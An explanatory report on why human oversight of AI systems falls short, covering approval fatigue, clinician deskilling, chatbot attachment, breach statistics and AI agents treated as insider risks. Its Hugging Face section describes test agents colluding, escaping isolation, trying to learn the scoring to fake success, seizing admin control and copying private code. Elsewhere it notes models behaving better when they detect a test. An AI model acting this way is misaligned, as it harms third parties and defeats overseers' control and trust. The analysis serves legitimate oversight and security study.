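Better AI systems make the reviewer's job harder in some ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this the irony of automation: the more capable a system is, the less prepared people are to step in when it fails. This is partly because people lose practice and partly because the remaining errors may be unusually hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if developers train an AI system on human judgements of its work, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't spot.

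People are also bad at finding things that seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed at least 40% of targets in some experiments where no more than 10% of the images contained one. Trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness. Reading code or an AI agent's report may differ from these visual tasks, but a reviewer who has approved 900 harmless actions in a row has similar reasons to expect the next one to be harmless.

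The effect is difficult to remove. The same paper describes an earlier series of experiments in which neither slowing people down nor having two people search together helped. The failure of searching together is a reason to require two reviewers to check separately, as Article 14 does for biometric matches. The only method that worked was inserting short runs with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms.

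A company could similarly plant known errors in the AI system's real output and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. This may not work better than adding a second reviewer, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen. But it would show the company how often its reviewers catch errors. If they caught 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. Their rate for real errors would probably be lower, because planting errors makes them more common and the company can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

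## Records of use: approvals, lost skills and attachment

Records of ordinary use can show, at least in part, how people treat an AI system after using it every day for months, which an experiment that takes an afternoon can't. Some of the most informative records concern programmers who let an AI agent run commands on their computers, doctors who use an AI system to help them look for early signs of bowel cancer, and people who talk to a chatbot for company.

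### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some actions can do real damage. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

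Still, a careful user could also approve 97% of requests, because most are for harmless routine commands. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users also turn down 3% of the harmless ones because they want the job done another way, a user who stops nine in ten dangerous requests would approve 96.9% of all requests. A user who stops only one in ten would approve 97.0%, so their approval rates barely differ even though the first user stops nine times as many dangerous requests.

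The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing sensible actions.

Anthropic contrasts these figures with how often users reject Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which is 39% of the time. The difference probably means that people look harder at some requests than at others. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much danger they overlook.

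A plan is also easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Of the 290 reports the paper examined, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information for an informed decision, so more attentive users would not have helped much. At least six reports involved both problems.

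Many people avoid permission requests. In June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allow any command and another 43% whose rules allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore leaves out many decisions by the people who found the requests most annoying.

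### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To test whether people read permission requests, researchers need to know which ones should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the evaluation concerned permission requests. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

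The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review added little, since testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

The test used a request with a known right answer, so it shows whether people decided correctly, which the approval rate does not. Most testers approved the dangerous command, so their approval was not working as a safeguard. Some may have read the command without understanding it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, but the reason is not clear. People have more to lose on their own projects, though they may also trust the agent more there. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the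 dangerous one, and at least some of them must have been reading the requests.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Even early in a session, then, they approved about 83%. Either they brought the habit of approving requests from their everyday work, or many people never read such requests closely.

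Even the decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more requests, so careless testers may have been over-represented among those who had already answered 50. Randomly choosing in advance when each tester would see the dangerous request would not fully remove this bias, because some slow testers would never reach a late one. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same number of requests and vary only the position of the dangerous one.

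Anthropic used the result to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change it began rolling out on 14 August. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most permission requests. The company benefits because its agents can work longer without waiting for approval. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also commissioned the test and chose what to publish. That is no reason to dismiss a result as lopsided as 13.6%, but it would be good for an outside team to repeat the test with people working on their own code.

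In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's further claim that auto mode withstands prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

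Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap. The figures also don't show how common such harm is overall, because they cover only flagged sessions. But they suggest that people fail to stop dangerous actions on real projects as well as in tests.

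In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may then have to make difficult decisions after hours of not paying attention. But they may also look more closely at a rare request than at the fiftieth of the day. The test with paid testers did not cover this situation, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

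### Habits that form over months

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

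Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. The new strategy is sensible for mistakes the user can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger. The figures also compare different people, and the heaviest users may have been more trusting from the start.

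*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks the same 400 programmers over 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points. They also asked for corrections less often and put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines.

A general loosening of standards can't easily explain the rise, because approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The AI-written changes did not get smaller either. The agents may have improved, but approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. Reviewers may have learned which kinds of AI-written change they could safely approve with little scrutiny. Counting the faults in the changes they approved would help settle this.

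In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses, so the user may soon face a slightly different request for much the same thing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. By Anthropic's figures, a dangerous command that arrived after 50 other requests would get past about 19 people in 20.

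Asking people less often, and only about decisions they can judge, would help. An agent could submit a plan at the start, carry out the steps that are easy to undo and stop for approval before the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action. Many current products don't offer this kind of selective approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis in which users often had to choose between repeated requests and automated review that they could not inspect. Selective approval also depends on the software recognising which actions are irreversible. If it mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one, it will go ahead without asking.

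### Polish doctors before and after AI

A programmer who approves requests without reading them could presumably still read them with some effort. Losing the skill needed to judge them would be worse. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

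Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

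Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The date determined whether the system was on, so doctors could not have caused the fall by saving difficult patients for AI.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter, including the workload, could also have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 after it, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science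 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The results on AI days give another reason for doubt. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than without it a few months earlier. The same device had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so one might have expected about 34%. The doctors may have become less careful even with the system's help, but it is at least as likely that something else, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, lowered detection on all days.

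Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them also use it on other days, and so do worse than they otherwise would when it is off.

The fall was also much larger among the women. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. With so few doctors, a change in the circumstances of two or three could greatly affect the results. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

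### Later results from Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication appeared in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

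For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's rate without AI.

The trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their performance again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear after people stop using the system.

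The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden a loss of skill. The measure also excludes the smallest growths, which are probably the easiest to miss.

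A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. The Japanese researchers write in a later letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, that studies of lost skills differ too much in their methods for definitive conclusions.

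On this evidence, experienced doctors seem unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill after a few months, but they may well pay less attention when their usual help is missing. This could matter for security, because a reviewer who is used to a filter or a second opinion may do worse when it fails than they did before they had it, and an attacker may be able to choose when it fails.

Such tools can still be worth using. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at US veterans' hospitals that received an AI device, and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. An editorial published with that research warned that the device could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. Someone who has never learned a skill cannot fall back on it, and the Polish study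 can't show how large that problem is because its doctors were very experienced. Software companies may face a similar problem if new engineers only review code written by AI.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People can also depend on an AI system because they are fond of it. In March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the largest trial of such dependence up to that time. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine ways, which combined three versions (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

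Assigning people to use voice or text, and to have different types of conversation, had mixed and mostly modest effects. Voice at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Most clearly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial.

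That pattern doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers chose the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

Strong attachment seems to be rare, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on the threshold OpenAI chose, and showing these signs in a conversation doesn't amount to a diagnosis.

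### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed from ChatGPT the model many people had used for over a year, GPT-4o. Users protested, some because they saw GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and others because they missed its style or had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

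GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model there on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The announcement again drew protests, but OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August mainly to simplify the choice of models, not as a safety measure. But the model had a known safety problem. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update to it after a few days because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Families later sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, which OpenAI disputes. Warmth and ready agreement were also among the qualities people missed when the model disappeared, which suggests that a trait that makes a model risky can also make some users especially attached to it.

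When users are attached to a model, withdrawing it in response to a warning costs the company more. In a hypothetical case, a company suspects that a popular model has a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. If withdrawing the model would lose it $10 million in subscriptions, a company weighing only these sums would do so once the chance that the flaw was real exceeded 2%. If attached users would cancel in large numbers and raise the loss to $50 million, the company would wait until the chance exceeded 10%. Early evidence of a flaw is usually weak, so a higher threshold could mean months of delay.

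Besides hurting the company's business, withdrawing a chatbot overnight can distress people who rely on it, some of whom may be in a fragile state. A responsible company has to take that distress seriously, and it would be unfair to treat these users' protests only as an obstacle to safety.

The GPT-4o case is also a single, ambiguous example. The volume of complaints online doesn't show how many people were attached to the model, and OpenAI has not published how many cancelled their subscriptions. The company reversed the April update quickly, perhaps because people had had only a few days to get used to it. Attachment delayed the retirement of the whole model, but OpenAI eventually retired it once most users had moved on.

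A company might not be able to wait six months to withdraw a model with a dangerous flaw. It could prepare by deciding which test results would lead it to withdraw a model, and by telling users that this could happen without notice. It could also keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. For ordinary retirements, it could give people several months to adjust, so that they have less reason to see every withdrawal as a betrayal.

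## Human weaknesses and technical failures compared

Experiments can measure how often people click, approve or give in, but not how much real damage comes from people and how much from faulty technology. Breach statistics cover both causes. One of the largest collections, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), analyses more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, gathers its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it.

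### What Verizon counted

Attackers first got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. They started with phishing in 16%, stolen credentials, such as passwords, in 13%, and pretexting in 6%. Pretexting is a live exchange under a false identity, such as a call from someone posing as the help desk. People unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches, and a third party, such as a supplier, played a part in 48%.

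The 62% and the 31% overlap because they measure different things. The 31% counts only the first step of a breach, while the 62% counts any breach that somebody unintentionally helped along at any stage. If attackers enter through an unpatched mail server and then use it to trick an accountant into sending them the payroll, the breach counts towards both figures. The two ways of counting can give very different results. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of breaches but played a part at some stage in 39%.

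The two percentages also have different bases. The 31% excludes breaches that staff caused by mistake or misuse, which leaves about 20,000 cases, and roughly 6,200 of these began with a vulnerability. The 62% applies to all 22,000 breaches, so about 14,000 had a human element. The two groups could be entirely separate, or the larger could contain all of the smaller, so the published totals can't show how often a technical break-in also needed help from a person.

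The 62% figure is also an imperfect measure of the weaknesses that matter most for AI safeguards. It includes mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong customer, and leaves out deliberate misuse. Verizon counts misuse separately and found it in 766 breaches, or between 3% and 4% of the total. The most common motive for misuse was convenience (60%), as when employees email company data to a personal account so they can work from home. Espionage was a motive in only 4%. None of Verizon's categories of action covers over-reliance on AI.

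The third-party figure includes most attacks on flaws in a supplier's software, so a break-in through an unpatched commercial program can count towards both the 48% and the 31%, even if the supplier's staff had no contact with the attacker. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a contractor's employee misuses access, as one reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work computers, up from 15%. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents this as a rise in unapproved use, but according to the full report, the 45% includes authorised use. The share of users who reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to their employer is a better indicator of unapproved use, and it fell from 72% to 67%. If these percentages apply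 to the same regular users, about 30% of employees were using such accounts, up from 11% a year earlier. Unapproved use therefore probably did almost triple, but it was lower in both years than the press release suggests. Source code was the data that employees most often sent to outside AI services.

These figures end in October 2025 and cover all industries, with no separate results for AI companies. The human element varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts it at 54% in healthcare and 69% in public administration, and an AI company might fall outside that range. The figures also predate models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so the technical share could well be higher now.

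Year-to-year changes are less reliable than they look. Verizon's set of contributors changes, and this time it collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often use one software flaw against many victims, which may explain part of the rise in the use of software flaws from 20% to 31%. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% partly because Verizon began tracking pretexting as a separate first step. Without that change, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%.

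### Who failed to patch the server?

David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine, object to "human error" as an explanation. *Behind Human Error*, which they wrote with several colleagues, and Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* argue that the label often marks the point where an investigation stopped. Anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the action that would have prevented the accident, but the person involved had less information and several goals to meet at once. Woods and Dekker therefore want investigators to ask why the person's action seemed sensible at the time.

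An unpatched server is a good test of this objection. Suppose attackers steal files through a known vulnerability for which an update has been available for six weeks. An investigator who looks only at the vulnerability will call this a technical failure. Another who asks why it was still there will find that an administrator did not install the update, and may call it human error. A third may learn that a manager refused to take the server offline during a busy period, or that the company employed too few administrators. All these accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies.

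Verizon's data support looking beyond the administrator when vulnerabilities go unfixed, because the number to fix has also grown. In 2025 the median organisation had to fix 16 vulnerabilities from the US government's catalogue of those attackers are known to have used, up from 11. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued vulnerabilities found on their systems, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days.

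The same point is clearer in a larger set of records, each of which covers one vulnerability on one system. The number of records rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, although the number of organisations hardly changed. The share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Organisations therefore fixed about 216 million within four weeks in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%. Individual carelessness can't easily explain why they fell further behind while fixing more.

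The objection is weaker for deliberate misuse. Google's open access to documents made Linwei Ding's theft easier, but no backlog or confusing screen led him to copy them. The objection also applies as much to "technical failure" as to "human error", because a programmer wrote the faulty code and a tester missed the fault. If investigators trace the causes back far enough, every technical failure becomes a human one and the distinction is useless.

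A comparison therefore needs a rule for separating human failures from technical ones. This section counts a failure as human if someone misused access, fell for a deception or trusted an AI system too much. Under this rule, the unpatched server is a technical failure, even if the administrator was negligent. It would be a case of over-reliance if the administrator had skipped the update because an AI tool wrongly reported that the server was safe.

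This label doesn't determine what the company should do about the server. It could turn on automatic updates, take the server off the public internet or hire another administrator, but dismissing the current one would not accomplish any of these.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Unlike the hackers in the Binance theft three months later, the agents didn't need to deceive an employee.

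*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fake success on tasks they could not solve. They assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

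Between 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets on its platform.

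People at OpenAI had made several decisions that allowed this to happen or continue. They switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, a model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and standing instructions of a public product. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

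Staff also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuild.

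OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of AI agents that its staff used for coding, but paid much less attention to agents in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, on 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence of its agents' role three days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

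The break-in is still best described as a technical failure, because the models behaved in ways nobody intended and the barriers around them had flaws. But the decision of 27 June comes close to over-reliance, since staff let an AI system continue when they arguably should have stopped it. They may have trusted the barriers more than the agents. OpenAI has not published what the staff knew or why they made that decision.

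Blaming the people on call would end the investigation too early, a mistake that Woods and Dekker criticise. OpenAI is now writing rules about which warning signs require action and who can halt a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The need for these rules suggests that the people on call in June had little guidance. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack, because the models had learned some of these behaviours in training and would have been used in other tests. But it would have given people more time to see the pattern.

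The account of these decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and the company's own investigation was outside the scope of their work. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as novel and hard to foresee. The company calls it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with the warnings in May, June and early July.

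Even this case involved some ordinary human carelessness, since the agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. A count of any human involvement, like the one behind Verizon's 62%, might well include the case.

### Should organisations treat AI systems as insiders?

Some researchers would describe agents like those at OpenAI as insiders. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US government describe AI models in sensitive roles this way. A misaligned model's goals, and so its actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. The authors come from Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

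The argument for treating AI models as insider risks starts from the US government's definition, in which an insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that harms national security. AI models increasingly have such access. They run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have also leaked information, attempted blackmail and sabotaged work. Because the definition covers unwitting harm, the argument doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything.

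Most existing rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not apply to AI models. To close this gap, Pistillo and colleagues propose that agencies test each model in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously, and keep controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and monitoring. Agencies would also define which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

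The gap is probably real, but the claim that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in use than in an adversarial test. The Hugging Face case also fits only partly. The agents resembled insiders at OpenAI, where they had authorised access to some systems, but they were outside attackers to Hugging Face, and a programme for its own insiders would not have covered them.

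The security measures that carry over best from people to AI agents are those that don't rely on honesty. A company can give an AI agent only the access its task requires, record what it does, require approval for dangerous actions and withdraw its access at any time. RAND's proposed cap on the combined output of everyone who works with model weights also suits AI agents, because hundreds of them can each take a small amount of data.

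Employee vetting works poorly for AI models, which have no debts, relatives or former employers to ask about. The nearest equivalent is a model's record in training and tests, which may mislead if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Newer Claude models may have done this in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. No one has shown that the threat of dismissal or prosecution deters a model as it might deter an employee. Bribery and blackmail matter less for models, but attackers can use prompt injection, which works much like social engineering.

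The largest difference is that a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of betraying the company. On average ten will do so, and at least one almost certainly will. Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy betray the company. The average is again ten, but there is a 99% chance of no betrayals and a 1% chance of 1,000 at once. A company used to catching the occasional dishonest employee would be poorly prepared for so many betrayals at once.

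Shared flaws also weaken the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action if copies of the same model take the place of those people, because the copies may fail together. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, only about 1,200 used the message system, which shows that copies don't all act alike. But those 1,200 recruited one another, so their behaviour was far from independent.

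In other respects a model is easier to supervise than a person. A company can run the same test on it a thousand times, replay an incident with one detail changed and read its written reasoning. OpenAI says its models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the scoring system. Reading the reasoning helps only as long as models write down what drives their actions. A company can also shut down a model without the disciplinary hearing an employee might get. OpenAI had stopped nearly all work with the models behind the attack by 23 July, three days after it found evidence of their role.

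Calling a model an insider can also draw attention away from the people who decided what it could access. An employee who sells secrets can go to prison for it, but someone else has to answer for what a model does. Investigators could find it convenient to stop at "rogue AI", just as they have with "human error". It seems better to apply insider-threat controls to models but keep classifying misaligned behaviour as a technical failure.

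### The two kinds of failure side by side

The table compares human weaknesses with technical failures and shows how good the evidence is. The measured figures come from organisations in general. Comparable figures for AI companies are unknown.

| | Human weaknesses | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Measured: people unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches | Measured: a software vulnerability was the first step in 31% of breaches |
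| Cost to the attacker | Measured for phishing: less than three cents per personalised email. Unknown for recruiting an insider | Inferred: low for a published vulnerability, higher for a new one |
| Ease of detection | Unknown: nobody has counted the insiders who escape notice | Inferred: easy for known vulnerabilities, hard for new ones |
| Reach | Inferred: as far as the person's access extends | Inferred: up to every copy of the same software or model |
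| Speed of repair | Inferred: minutes to withdraw one person's access, much longer to change habits | Measured for listed vulnerabilities: a median of 43 days. Unknown for misaligned models |
| Repetition across sites | Measured for mock phishing: a median click rate of 1.4% | Measured for listed vulnerabilities: 35% still open after four weeks |

The two figures in the first row count different things, so they can't show which kind of failure is more common. A fairer comparison counts only the first step in each breach, which was phishing or pretexting in 22% of cases and exploiting a vulnerability in 31%. Including stolen credentials would make deception the more common first step if most of them came from deceived employees, but attackers also buy passwords or collect them with malicious software, and the source is often unknown.

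According to Verizon, criminals who sell access to company networks typically ask about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. These prices don't show whether deceiving people is cheaper than exploiting technical vulnerabilities, because the sellers may have used either method. They do suggest that an attacker with a modest budget can often buy initial access instead of having to gain it themselves. Access to an AI company's most sensitive systems would presumably cost far more, if anyone offered it.

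AI probably makes both routes easier for attackers. Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques these users sought help with for getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved vulnerabilities. Most of the help concerned well-known methods, and less than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare. The help with phishing has so far had no visible effect on Verizon's breach figures, and phishing's share of the first steps in breaches has barely changed in several years. Better phishing messages may make little difference because the people receiving them were already easy enough to fool.

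The evidence on detection is the weakest in the comparison for both human and technical failures, because breaches that nobody notices don't appear in statistics. A company can scan its servers for known vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, but it has no equivalent test for whether an employee will later misuse their access. Misuse also looks much like ordinary work. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns, and says this simple check has caught numerous breaches. New technical flaws can be just as hard to detect. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face more than a week before an alert led to the investigation that exposed them.

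One person's access can be enormous, so human weaknesses can have more reach than the table row implies. The Binance hackers needed to compromise only a few engineers' computers to steal billions. Reach depends heavily on how a company divides up access, which it can change for both people and software.

Repair times for human weaknesses and technical failures are harder to compare than the 43-day median suggests. Installing an update permanently removes the vulnerability it fixes, while training barely changed how often hospital staff clicked on phishing links. But a company can often fix a human weakness with technology, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Companies that supply cloud services took about a month to fix half of the cases where such protections were missing or faulty. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months,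 though that figure is based on only 354 findings.

Misaligned behaviour may take the longest to repair. OpenAI could close the routes its agents had used, but the rebuild in early July had already shown that such a repair may not last long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Changing what the models try to do is an unsolved research problem, so no one can say how long it will take.

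The figures in the last row suggest that human failures repeat from site to site at least as reliably as technical ones, though people often attribute them to local bad luck. Suppose an attacker sends a phishing message to ten companies with 100 employees each, and each employee has an independent 1.4% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click at a given company is 76%, so the attacker can expect a click at seven or eight of the ten. If each company instead has one server with a listed vulnerability, three or four of the servers will still be vulnerable after four weeks. However, a click is only a first step, whereas an open vulnerability may let the attacker straight in.

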